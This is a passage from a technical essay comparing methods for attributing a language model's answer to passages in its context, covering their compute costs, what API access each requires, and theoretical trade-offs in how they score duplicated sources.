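ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs about 15–25% better than LASSO, the regression that ContextCite uses. The tests included HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences as units. LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, which suggests that it was limited by the interactions it leaves out rather than by a shortage of data. But a 100-sentence context would have needed roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs in this comparison, while ContextCite normally uses 32 to 256, so the advantage may not hold with so few runs.

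The assumption about smaller groups can also fail. If two units matter only as a pair, and neither has any effect when we average over the other, there is no reason for a tree to select either one first. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) proposes another estimator, ProxySHAP, and reports that only KernelSHAP-IQ beat it, and only with enough evaluations.

### What the model already knows

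Interactions can also involve what the model remembers from training. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got the true-or-false question wrong 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle.

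The model may also have stored a fact that the context states, in which case deleting every passage has no effect on its output. Its memory acts as another copy of the fact, which perturbation methods cannot delete.

Trinh and colleagues tested this directly by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training documents and three from documents the fine-tuned model had not seen. Besides ContextCite and TokenShapley, they tested AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out with less compute, and TracLLM, which adds a search to make removal practical in long contexts.

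The rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings and the top positions count most. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall after fine-tuning, while those from TokenShapley hardly changed. TracLLM was usually best at choosing passages that were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer, but its rankings were among the least consistent.

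Trinh and colleagues count these changes against the methods because they think a passage that supports a correct answer should keep its score even if the model also knows the fact. Such a score would measure corroboration more than contribution. If the model no longer needs a passage after fine-tuning, the passage's measured contribution should fall. TokenShapley's scores stay nearly constant because it compares internal vectors instead of measuring changes in the answer's probability, so their stability isn't necessarily an advantage.

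A further test converted each method's scores into labels to see whether they separated passages in the training documents from new ones. All the results were close to the chance level of 0.5, with a best of 0.52. But Trinh and colleagues used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages and the original model could not, so the fine-tuned model may not have needed the new passages either. A low score for a new passage could therefore be correct, even though the test would count it as an error. The result does show that we can't infer from a low score where the knowledge came from.

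Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages. When they changed the value in the passages, the model's answer changed to match in 191 of these cases (87%). So a model may take its answer from a passage even when deleting that passage has no effect, because the model can also produce the answer without it.

Conditional information can detect this in principle. In the earlier template, where passage 1 states either 1932 or 1958, the passage carries 0.71 bits regardless of what the model would answer without it. If the model would also answer "1932" 95% of the time from memory, deleting a passage that states 1932 has no effect. Averaging over versions of the passage still captures how the model responds to it, as long as some versions contradict the model's memory. A variant of RISE that uses deletion instead of this average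 loses the advantage.

Attention and plain gradients are computed from a run with the passages already in the prompt, when it may no longer be possible to tell whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues found that the answer token's probability and entropy in such a run didn't help identify memory-based claims on any of the six models, but the same quantities from a run without the passages did. They didn't test attention or hidden states, which may contain information that the output probabilities don't.

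Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing questions the model cannot answer from memory. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Koopman, 2026) uses questions about fictional events for this reason. Such questions make it easier to study the effect of the passages, but they don't show how a method handles facts the model has already learned.

### What the context-level rating covers

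Sengupta and colleagues seem to use "context-level" to refer only to the size of the unit. They define context units as blocks such as instructions, retrieved passages and dialogue turns, and acknowledge that RISE gives up token-level detail. In a second comparison, they call explanations of such units "native" to RISE and "limited" in older methods.

In that sense, the ticks for perturbation and RISE are justified, but the crosses for attention and gradients are too strict, since both can produce passage scores, even if the sums are often unreliable. Interactions and stored knowledge would have to be rated separately for each method, because methods in the same family differ. For example, SPEX and leave-one-out are both perturbation methods, but only SPEX is designed to detect interactions. Replacing the date in a passage can show whether the model's answer relies on the passage or on stored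 knowledge, while deleting the passage often can't.

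## What does each method cost to run?

Suppose a search engine returns 20 passages of 200 tokens each, and the model writes a 50-token answer. If we ignore the short instruction and question, the original run covers 4,050 tokens. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the common approximation that a pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one pass over this prompt and answer takes about 65 trillion operations.

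For a given model, we can therefore compare methods by the number of tokens they process once the answer exists:

| Method | Further runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, weights kept | 0 | 0 |
| Input gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 4,050 each way |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 202,500 each way |
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 77,000 |
| Linear surrogate, 32 removals | 32 | 65,600 |
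| Linear surrogate, 256 removals | 256 | 524,800 |
| Conditional information, five versions of each passage | 80 | 324,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 1 million | 2.1 billion |

The number of runs can be a poor measure of the compute a method needs. A surrogate with 32 removals makes more runs than leave-one-out but processes fewer tokens, because each run contains only half of the passages on average. At ten full-length runs per second, leave-one-out would take about 2 seconds and exact Shapley values about 15 hours. Leave-one-out runs are independent, so several processors can share them, while an adaptive method like the bandit approach needs earlier results to choose the next removal.

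Gradient methods need a new forward pass because text-generation software normally discards the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. The backward pass can take longer than the forward pass. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2's running time with that of each pass on Llama-3.1-8B, and judging by their ratios, the backward pass appears to have taken about four times as long as the forward pass.

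The compute required also depends on the target. Explaining the log-probability of the whole 50-token answer takes one backward pass, but explaining each token separately takes 50. Leave-one-out needs no extra runs to explain the tokens separately, since each run already gives the log-probability of every answer token.

Software settings can matter as much as the method. *LLM Attribution Classes*, the documentation for the open-source library Captum, covers leave-one-out, Shapley and surrogate methods. By default, Captum scores the answer one token at a time to reproduce the original generation process, so a 50-token answer takes 50 sequential steps for every changed prompt. Another setting scores the whole answer in one pass, which is more efficient but may produce slightly different numbers.

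### Attention weights that the software never stores

Attention needs no further run if the software kept the weights, but they take up a lot of memory. With 32 layers of 32 heads and 2 bytes per weight, the full matrices need

$$32\times32\times4{,}050^2\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx 34\ \text{GB}.$$

The usual attention score needs only the rows for the 50 answer tokens, which take about 0.4 GB. With a prompt ten times as long, the full matrices would take about 3.3 TB and the answer's rows about 4 GB.

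Fast attention software avoids storing the attention matrices. FlashAttention, for example, computes them in small blocks, keeps running totals for the softmax and discards the weights. A second calculation must then compute the attention rows for the answer from the model's stored internal states. Even with this step, AT2 took less than half as long as a forward pass when Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed it on Hotpot QA prompts.

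Attention rollout needs more memory because it tracks the weights through every position, not only the answer's. It can still avoid the 34 GB by processing one layer at a time, at about 1 GB per layer, and keeping only the average over the heads.

### Does caching save RISE from rerunning the model?

Sengupta and colleagues give RISE a tick for use at inference time and perturbation a cross. They say RISE needs little compute because a prompt has few context units, users can group similar units, and cached representations and next-token distributions remove the need to rerun the model for each unit. The first two reasons would also reduce the compute needed for leave-one-out, so the difference between the ratings depends on caching.

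To score passage 7, RISE compares the output of the original run with the average output over all the texts that could have appeared in that passage's place. A cache of the original run doesn't contain this average, because the vector stored for passage 7 represents the passage's actual content, not how the model would have answered if the content had been different.

There are at least three ways to obtain or approximate the average:

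- Delete each passage and run the model again. This takes 20 runs, the same as leave-one-out.
- Write four alternatives to each passage and run the model on each. This takes 80 runs.
- Estimate it from a log of earlier prompts and their outputs. This takes no new runs.

The caching claim is true only for the third option. With a log of 1,000 prompts, the estimation itself could take little compute. If each prompt has 20 units and each unit is a vector of 4,096 numbers, comparing all pairs of prompts takes about 0.1 trillion operations, far fewer than a single pass of the 8-billion-parameter model.

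However, someone had to run the model on those 1,000 prompts first, and the prompts must be similar enough for the estimator to compare them. The result is an average over the log. It might show that the first search result usually matters more than the fifth, but not whether that result mattered for a particular answer. That may be enough to monitor a system, but it doesn't replace a leave-one-out score for a single answer. Sengupta and colleagues report no running times, and their cost formula covers the estimation but not the model runs that supply its data.

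### AttriBoT: four ways to speed up leave-one-out

Many leave-one-out runs repeat the same work. AttriBoT reduces this with four techniques, which can also work in combination.

The first is to reuse the computation for the beginning of the prompt. In an autoregressive model, the keys and values at each position depend only on the text up to that position. If we delete passage 12, the keys and values for passages 1 to 11 stay the same, so the model only has to process passages 13 to 20 and the answer. Over all 20 deletions, this reduces the number of tokens processed from 77,000 to 39,000. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times, less than the 2 times that the token counts suggest. The scores change only by tiny rounding differences.

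This technique helps surrogate methods much less. They remove passages at random, so a run with ten passages can reuse only those from the original prompt that come before the first missing one, about one on average.

The second technique is a search in stages. Suppose we divide the 20 passages into five groups of four. We remove one group at a time, keep only the group with the highest score, and then remove its four passages one by one from the shortened prompt. The model reads 16 passages in each of the first five runs and three in each of the next four, or 92 in total. With plain leave-one-out, it reads 19 passages in each of 20 runs, or 380 in total, so the search is about four times faster.

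The search assumes that a group's score is close to the sum of its members' scores. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between paragraphs' scores and the sums of their sentences' scores. But the assumption fails when copies are in different groups. Both groups then get low scores, and the search may discard both.

It can also fail when an answer needs two passages from different groups. Both groups get high scores, but if we keep only one, the shortened prompt no longer supports the answer, and removing the remaining passage may change very little. Keeping more groups reduces this risk. Liu and colleagues generally recommend keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences for questions that depend on a small part of the context, and strongly recommend removing duplicates before using leave-one-out.

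In the third technique, the large model writes the answer and a smaller model from the same family scores it under each deletion. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one for scoring cuts the arithmetic by a factor of almost 9, and a 1-billion-parameter model cuts it by a factor of 70. On HotpotQA, the two smaller models' scores had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those of Llama 3.1 70B.

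These correlations are high, but the scores still describe the small model. If the large model can give the opening date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge without the passage that contains it and the small model can't, the small model will depend more on that passage. The small model's score will then overstate how much the large model's answer depends on the passage.

The fourth technique uses the small model only to select passages, which the large model then scores. In our example, an 8-billion-parameter model could score all 20 passages and pass the five highest-scoring ones to the 70-billion-parameter model. This would be about six times faster than plain leave-one-out on the large model. In the experiments, the ten sources that Llama 8B ranked highest included 85% of the sources with unusually high scores under Llama 70B.

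Liu and colleagues tested combinations of these techniques on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using about 1,000 questions from each of SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, which asks about scientific papers. The main test measured how well each fast method ranked the sources that stood out under exact leave-one-out. AttriBoT could be more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out while remaining more faithful to it than earlier methods. Measured against human-marked evidence on HotpotQA, a 300-fold speed-up reduced mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, by only 10%.

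The exception was HotpotQA with Qwen 72B, where summed attention weights did unusually well and offered a trade-off between speed and accuracy that AttriBoT didn't beat. The main test measures the effect of removing one source from the full prompt, which puts ContextCite at a disadvantage because it estimates average effects under random removals.

Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT can be 30 times faster than generating the answer. Together with the 300-fold speed-up, this suggests that exact leave-one-out took roughly ten times as long as generation, even though the average prompt had about 40 to 50 sources in two datasets and 38 in the third. The ratio is this low because rescoring an answer takes much less time than generating one.

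### Sketching all the removals at once

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* proposes an algorithm with an error guarantee, which AttriBoT lacks. The algorithm uses derivatives to estimate the effects of all $n$ removals together, and runs the model to compute exact effects only for the units whose estimates look least certain.

The first step is to allow partial removal. Each unit gets a weight $w_i$, where 0 leaves it in place, 1 removes it, and a value in between weakens the attention it receives. Let $\phi(w)$ be the answer's log-probability, and let $e_i$ stand for removing unit $i$ alone. A Taylor expansion then gives

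$$\phi(e_i)=\phi(0)+\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}+\frac12\frac{\partial^2\phi}{\partial w_i^2}+\cdots,$$

with all derivatives taken at the original prompt. One backward pass supplies the first derivative for every unit. The second-order terms are harder because they lie on the diagonal of an $n\times n$ matrix, and computing the whole matrix would be expensive.

Random directions make it possible to estimate the diagonal without the full matrix. Suppose there are two units and the matrix, including the factor of one half, is

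$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-0.3&0.1\\0.1&-0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

We choose a vector $g$ of random signs, compute $Mg$ from how fast the gradient changes in the direction $g$, and multiply each entry of $Mg$ by the matching sign in $g$. For $g=(1,1)$, the result is $(-0.2,-0.1)$. For $g=(1,-1)$, it is $(-0.4,-0.3)$. The average is $(-0.3,-0.2)$, which is exactly the diagonal of $M$ because the interaction of 0.1 is added once and subtracted once. With many units, averaging over a small number of directions approximates the diagonal. The actual algorithm uses random complex numbers instead of signs, which also work for the higher-order terms.

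The guarantee requires *stability*, which means that the terms of the expansion must shrink quickly as their order rises. If they do, the algorithm estimates all leave-one-out values to an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with 99% probability, using

$$O\!\left(\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)$$

evaluations. The second expression doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, but it grows quickly with accuracy. Going from $\varepsilon=0.1$ to $\varepsilon=0.01$ multiplies it by 14.

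The paper also proves a matching lower bound. For quadratic functions, the task is the same as estimating a matrix's diagonal from its products with chosen vectors, and no method can always do this with substantially fewer products. The bound applies to algorithms that can access only outputs, gradients and the derivatives of gradients in chosen directions. An algorithm that used the model's internal structure might do better.

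The result is less practical than the formula suggests. The formula leaves out the constants in the proof, which are large enough that $\varepsilon=0.01$ requires more than 30,000 random directions. Removing all 4,000 context tokens of our example one at a time would take less computation. Each evaluation also computes several orders of derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary pass.

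The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B on one prompt with 12 short news items, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers removed that item exactly and estimated the effects of removing the others, using eight random directions in each of 128 trials. The first four orders of terms decreased in size, which is consistent with stability, and the estimates varied less than those of an older sketching method. The researchers call these experiments extremely minimal and acknowledge that 12 ordinary removals may be faster.

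### Paying once or paying for every answer

AT2 needs about 64,000 passes to learn its coefficients, and then less than half a pass per answer. A surrogate with 32 removals needs no training but uses 32 passes per answer. Ignoring differences in prompt length, AT2 uses fewer total passes after about 2,000 answers. A service that explains 10,000 answers a day would reach that point in about five hours. For a researcher studying only 50 answers, the surrogate would use fewer passes.

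The coefficients belong to one model, so a new version of the model probably requires new training, although a new task may not.

A small proxy model can compete with AT2 even for a heavily used service. For our 20 passages, leave-one-out on a 1-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter of the compute of one pass of a 70-billion-parameter model, and it needs no training. However, the service must keep a second model in memory, and the scores explain the proxy rather than the large model.

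Conditional information can also require a lot of one-off work. Estimating it from a log requires a suitable collection of prompts, and the learned selector that Sengupta and colleagues propose must be trained alongside the language model. ARC-JSD's speed-up over ContextCite, by contrast, applies to each answer.

### What can a user of a commercial model run?

The cheapest method is no use if it needs information that the provider withholds. The methods fall into three levels of access:

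| Required access | Methods |
|---|---|
| The model's weights and internal states | Attention, gradients, AT2, sketching |
| The log-probability of a given text after any prompt | Leave-one-out, ContextCite and other rescoring methods |
| Generated text only | gSMILE, or replacing a fact and asking again |

Conditional information mainly targets the full next-token distribution, so it can require more than the log-probability of one answer. A service that returns only the most likely tokens leaves out part of that distribution.

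OpenAI's interface illustrates the gap between the second and third levels. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists an option to return log-probabilities with the model's output messages. These are for the text the model has just written, but rescoring requires the probability of the original answer after a passage is removed, when the model may write a different answer.

If the interface also returns the most likely alternatives, the user can partly get around this for a one-token answer like "1932" by looking for it among them. For the 50-token answer, the user would have to supply the answer so far and request the next token 50 times for each deletion, or 1,000 times for 20 passages. This works only if the model continues the supplied text instead of starting a new message, and if the right token appears among the alternatives every time.

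Even the log-probabilities of generated text aren't always available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports obtaining them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Asking for two or more alternatives per token caused server errors on all of these except GPT-5.1, though another user later found that it worked on GPT-5.4. For other GPT-5 models, the thread quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports receiving empty lists of log-probabilities when the output had to follow a fixed data format. These reports come from users' tests, not official documentation, and don't cover GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.

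Reasoning models write a long intermediate text before the answer. If we keep that text fixed when we delete a passage from the prompt, it can hide the passage's effect, just as the earlier sentences of a long answer can. If we let the model write new reasoning, we have to run a full generation for every deletion.

If we can see only the generated text, we can still estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but detecting a small effect takes many samples. Suppose that deleting a passage lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.95 to 0.93. To detect this drop at two standard errors, we would need about 1,100 answers with the passage and 1,100 without it. Rescoring would measure the same drop with one extra pass.

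Some providers support reusing the beginning of a prompt. OpenAI lets a user mark the exact end of a reusable section and offers further caching options for GPT-5.6 and later models. This reuse could reduce the computation needed for repeated deletions, as AttriBoT's first technique does, but it doesn't supply the missing log-probabilities.

A user can also score the commercial model's answer with an open model, which requires only the text of the prompt and the answer. Liu and colleagues tested mismatched pairs, such as Mistral 7B as a proxy for Llama 70B, and found that the approach still worked but was somewhat less accurate than with a proxy from the same family. They could check this because Llama's weights are public. With a closed model, the user can't compute the exact scores, so they don't know how far off the proxy's scores are.

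## Can one method do well on all four axes?

A better design could fix some of these methods' weaknesses, but not all, because some reasonable demands on the scores contradict each other.

### Three demands on copies

Suppose that passage A is the only one in the bridge prompt that gives the year, and that it raises the probability of "1932" by 0.8. We then add an identical copy, B, which leaves the probability unchanged. We might ask three things of the scores:

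- *Equal treatment*: identical copies get the same score.
- *Completeness*: the scores sum to the total change in the output.
- *Invariance*: adding a copy leaves the original's score alone.

When A is the only passage, completeness requires its score to be 0.8. When we add B, invariance keeps A's score at 0.8 and equal treatment gives B the same score, so the scores sum to 1.6. This violates completeness, because the two passages together still raise the probability by only 0.8. The argument works for any original score except 0 and doesn't depend on how a method computes its scores, so no method can meet all three demands.

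| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Demands it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0.4 | Equal treatment, completeness |
| Each passage scored alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | Equal treatment, invariance |
| All credit to the first copy | 0.8 | 0 | Completeness, invariance |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | Equal treatment |

Conditional information also meets only the equal-treatment requirement, since both copies score 0 bits. RISE's shares sum to 1 rather than to the change in the output.

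Scoring A and B as one unit avoids the contradiction, but only if we already know that they are copies.

### Giving up equal treatment

Ordinary Shapley values average over all orders of adding the passages. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes giving some orders more weight than others. This gives up equal treatment but keeps the other standard properties, including completeness. If B is a newspaper's rewrite of agency report A, we could allow only the orders in which A is added before B. A then gets the full 0.8 and B gets 0, wherever they appear in the prompt.

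This also protects the scores of other passages. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that when one of two features is duplicated exactly, the other feature's score changes because the weight on its contribution when the duplicated feature is present rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This is why the score for the list of prime ministers rose from 0.40 to 0.53 when a second passage repeated the year. If we know that the duplicate derives from the original, asymmetric Shapley values leave both original scores unchanged.

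Asymmetric Shapley values require someone to supply a causal order. The software package *shapr* (2025), which includes them, needs at least a partial ordering of the features. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation. Publication dates or links may show which text in a prompt came first, but search results often don't include this information.

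Even a correct order only records where the text came from. Asymmetric Shapley values would credit the agency report even if the model took the year from the rewrite. That may be the right rule for paying the agency, but it doesn't show which passage the model used.

### Payments that copying cannot raise

Payments need a weaker form of invariance. If a publisher posts its passage twice, the two postings together must earn no more than the original did, but the original's score may fall.

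*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) proves that even this conflicts with completeness if sellers are anonymous. If two sellers have identical data, one can raise its share from half to two thirds by adding a copy, as with the two publishers earlier. The marketplace can't prevent this while paying out the full amount, because it can't tell the copy from a third seller's data.

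Their solution gives up completeness by reducing each seller's payment according to how similar its data is to everyone else's. In their example, copying cuts the first seller's share of the full payment from 0.18 to 0.09. But by the same formula, the second seller's share falls from 0.18 to 0.045, although that seller did nothing. Copying is no longer profitable under this rule, but a seller could still use it to hurt a competitor.

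*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) compares several scores under this kind of copying. One is the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a unit's contribution over all sets of the other units, weighting every set equally. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares has these values as its coefficients if each unit is kept with probability one half. ContextCite's surrogate therefore estimates Banzhaf values on the logit scale, apart from the effect of its penalty on large coefficients.

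Suppose that publishers 1 and 2 both provide the year, and publisher 1 posts its passage several times. The two publishers' total scores are then as follows:

| Postings by publisher 1 | Shapley: publisher 1 | Shapley: publisher 2 | Banzhaf: publisher 1 | Banzhaf: publisher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
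| 9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The pattern for publisher 1 is general. Han and colleagues prove that as publisher 1 adds copies, its total Shapley value rises towards what its passage would be worth alone, here 0.8. Its Banzhaf total doesn't change with the first copy, then falls towards 0 with further copies. Leave-one-out also resists copying, but it gives both publishers 0 even before any copying, when each has posted once.

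The result for Shapley values requires *submodularity*, which means that a unit adds less when more units are already present. Prompts that combine facts don't meet this condition. In the prime minister example, repeating the year lowered its combined Shapley value from 0.40 to 0.27, so copying would have reduced the payment. Its combined Banzhaf value stayed at 0.40.

A publisher gains little by slightly changing the copies. Han and colleagues show that if each altered copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ when another copy is present, a publisher with $k$ extra copies earns at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ more than it would with exact copies. For one paraphrase that raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.93, the limit is $2\times0.03=0.06$.

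We can also keep the Shapley formula and change how we measure value. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an experiment in which one party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and another had images of 2 and 8. When value was measured by accuracy, the second party's total rose as it added up to four copies of its data, and the first party's fell. With a measure designed to resist replication, both parties received equal amounts.

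### Discounting repetition makes scores less stable

A second conflict appears when B is only nearly a copy. Suppose that A gives one of four equally likely years and the model always repeats the year in A. B gives the same year in 90% of prompts and one of the other three years in the rest. A reader who has seen only B is still partly uncertain about A, and this uncertainty is A's conditional information:

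$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{3}\approx0.63\text{ bits}$$

B scores 0 because it adds no information about the answer once we know A. Now suppose an editor corrects all the errors in B. The model, its answers and the text of 90% of the prompts stay the same, but A's score falls from 0.63 bits to 0.

| How often B matches A | Conditional information of A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|
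| 25% (no better than chance) | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 50% | 1.79 bits | 1.90 bits |
| 90% | 0.63 bits | 1.31 bits |
| 99% | 0.10 bits | 1.05 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1.00 bit |

The effect on RISE can be more abrupt. If an unrelated passage carries 0.01 bits, A's share of the credit falls from 98% when B is 90% accurate to zero when B is exact.

Any score that gives A full credit when B is unrelated and less when B is a copy must decrease at some point as B goes from unrelated to a copy. The Shapley values in the table fall only half as far as conditional information, because they average A's information with and without B. But they give B 0.69 bits when it is a 90% accurate copy, although the model never uses it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes giving credit to unused features as a general property of Shapley values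 that account for correlations between features.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for statistical models. It considers Shapley values stable but poor at identifying redundant variables, while conditional importance targets redundancy directly but can be unstable, partly because it is hard to estimate when variables are strongly related. The values in the table are exact, so the conflict there doesn't come from estimation error, but having to estimate them would make it worse. If B matches A 99% of the time, a log of 200 prompts contains only about two in which they differ, and the estimate for A depends heavily on those two.

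We could keep A's score constant by varying A independently of B. A then gets 2 bits and B gets 0, however accurate B normally is. But A and B would contradict each other in three quarters of the test prompts, even if they always agree in real use. Kumar and colleagues call this choice a catch-22 because we must either model the relationships between features or test the model on inputs unlike its training data. They cite work showing that a model can discriminate on realistic inputs yet look fair in a Kernel SHAP explanation, because it behaves differently on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP uses.

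### Context awareness against cost

Accounting for every possible interaction in an arbitrary model takes a lot of computation, because an exact method has to run the model on every set of passages. Suppose it skipped one set. A second model could give a different output for that set and the same output for all others. The two models would have different Shapley values, but the method would return the same scores for both.

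Approximation is easier, since each set has little weight in the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that with 20 passages, about 1,300 random orders are enough to estimate all the Shapley values to within 0.05, with 95% probability. This assumes that adding a passage never lowers the probability of the answer. Sampling these orders would take about 25,000 runs instead of a million, which is still too many for routine use.

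Methods that use far fewer runs have to assume something about the model, such as that effects are additive or that only a few groups are important. If the assumption is wrong, more runs may improve the fit without correcting the scores.

Learned methods like AT2 do most of their computation during training, but the accuracy of their scores depends on how closely new prompts resemble the training prompts. On a long legal contract in another language, for example, the attention heads may play different roles, but AT2 would still produce a full set of scores with no sign that they are unreliable. A service could check for this by running 32 removals on one answer in a hundred and comparing the results with AT2's scores, which adds an average of 0.32 passes per answer. This would detect a general decline in accuracy, but probably not a single bad explanation.

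### When each family does well

Sengupta and colleagues rate each family with ticks and crosses, which don't show these conditions. The table below instead lists when each family does well.

| Family | Redundancy | Stability | Context awareness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | If we remove duplicates from the prompt first | If the heads that count respond to content more than position | If we weight heads by their measured effects; pairs and stored knowledge need other tests | If we can access the model's internal states |
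| Gradients | If we use integrated gradients and want copies to share credit | If the target isn't saturated; evidence on rewording is scarce | If effects are close to additive; pairs need second derivatives | If we explain one target and have memory for a backward pass |
| Perturbation | If we remove all copies together | If we rescore a fixed answer and use enough masks to limit noise | If the removals include the groups that matter; stored knowledge needs replacement, not deletion | If there are few units, or a small proxy model gives similar scores |
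| Conditional information | If we score copies as a group, or only want to know what each unit adds | If the distribution of prompts stays fixed, including how much the units overlap | If the sampled prompts vary the relevant units together and sometimes contradict the model's memory | If we already have a suitable log of prompts and outputs |

In this table, as in the original ratings, attention and gradients take little compute, but only users with access to the model can use them this way. Conditional information no longer has the four unconditional ticks it had in the original ratings. The compute needed for perturbation can be manageable at inference time, especially for short prompts.

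### Which method fits which question?

For deciding what to cut from a prompt, the low scores that leave-one-out and conditional information give to copies are useful. Shapley values can mislead. In an example from Zheng and Raskutti, three variables form a chain, where each variable after the first is the previous one plus noise, and the outcome is the last variable plus noise. The first two variables add no information about the outcome once the last is known, but their Shapley values are 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for the last.

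Zheng and Raskutti's method takes a variable's smallest contribution instead of the average, which gives 0, 0 and 1 and correctly identifies the first two as redundant. It requires that a variable that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. This isn't true in the prime minister example, where the list of prime ministers adds nothing without the year. The list's smallest contribution is therefore 0, even though the question can't be answered without it. Leave-one-out would correctly keep the list.

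We should cut one unit at a time and rescore after each cut. If A and B both score 0 because they are copies of each other, deleting A raises B's score to, say, 0.8, so we know to keep B. For a template that serves many questions, we also need to average the scores over those questions, because a passage that one answer doesn't need may be essential for another.

The best way to test whether an answer depends on a fact is to remove every copy of the fact at once and rescore the answer. If the answer still scores well, replacing the fact's value everywhere can show whether the model still follows the prompt. Neither test requires a score for each passage.

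Shapley values are a reasonable starting point for sharing credit among sources because they distribute the full amount and treat equal contributions equally. If a platform knows who owns each document, it can calculate the values for owners instead of documents. If it doesn't, it can use Banzhaf values to remove the reward for copying, but part of the payment may then go undistributed. A platform that only wants to reward useful sources could use MaxShapley's ratings of support, while one that wants to pay for actual influence has to measure the effect of removing sources.

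Attention with learned coefficients is the most practical choice for live monitoring by a service that runs its own model. Its sensitivity to repetition may help detect planted instructions, since leave-one-out and ideal RISE would give repeated copies a score of 0. High attention is weak evidence that an instruction changed the output, so the service should follow up each alarm by removing all copies of the suspicious text. If 2% of answers triggered an alarm and each alarm required 20 removals, this would add an average of 0.4 passes per answer.

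Conditional-information estimates computed from a log are suited to slower monitoring. A weekly report could show that the system's answers depend less on retrieved passages than before, for example after a change to the search engine. The scores also change when passages overlap more, so the report should include a measure of overlap. Otherwise, the operator may see the effect of duplicated search results and conclude that the model has stopped using them.
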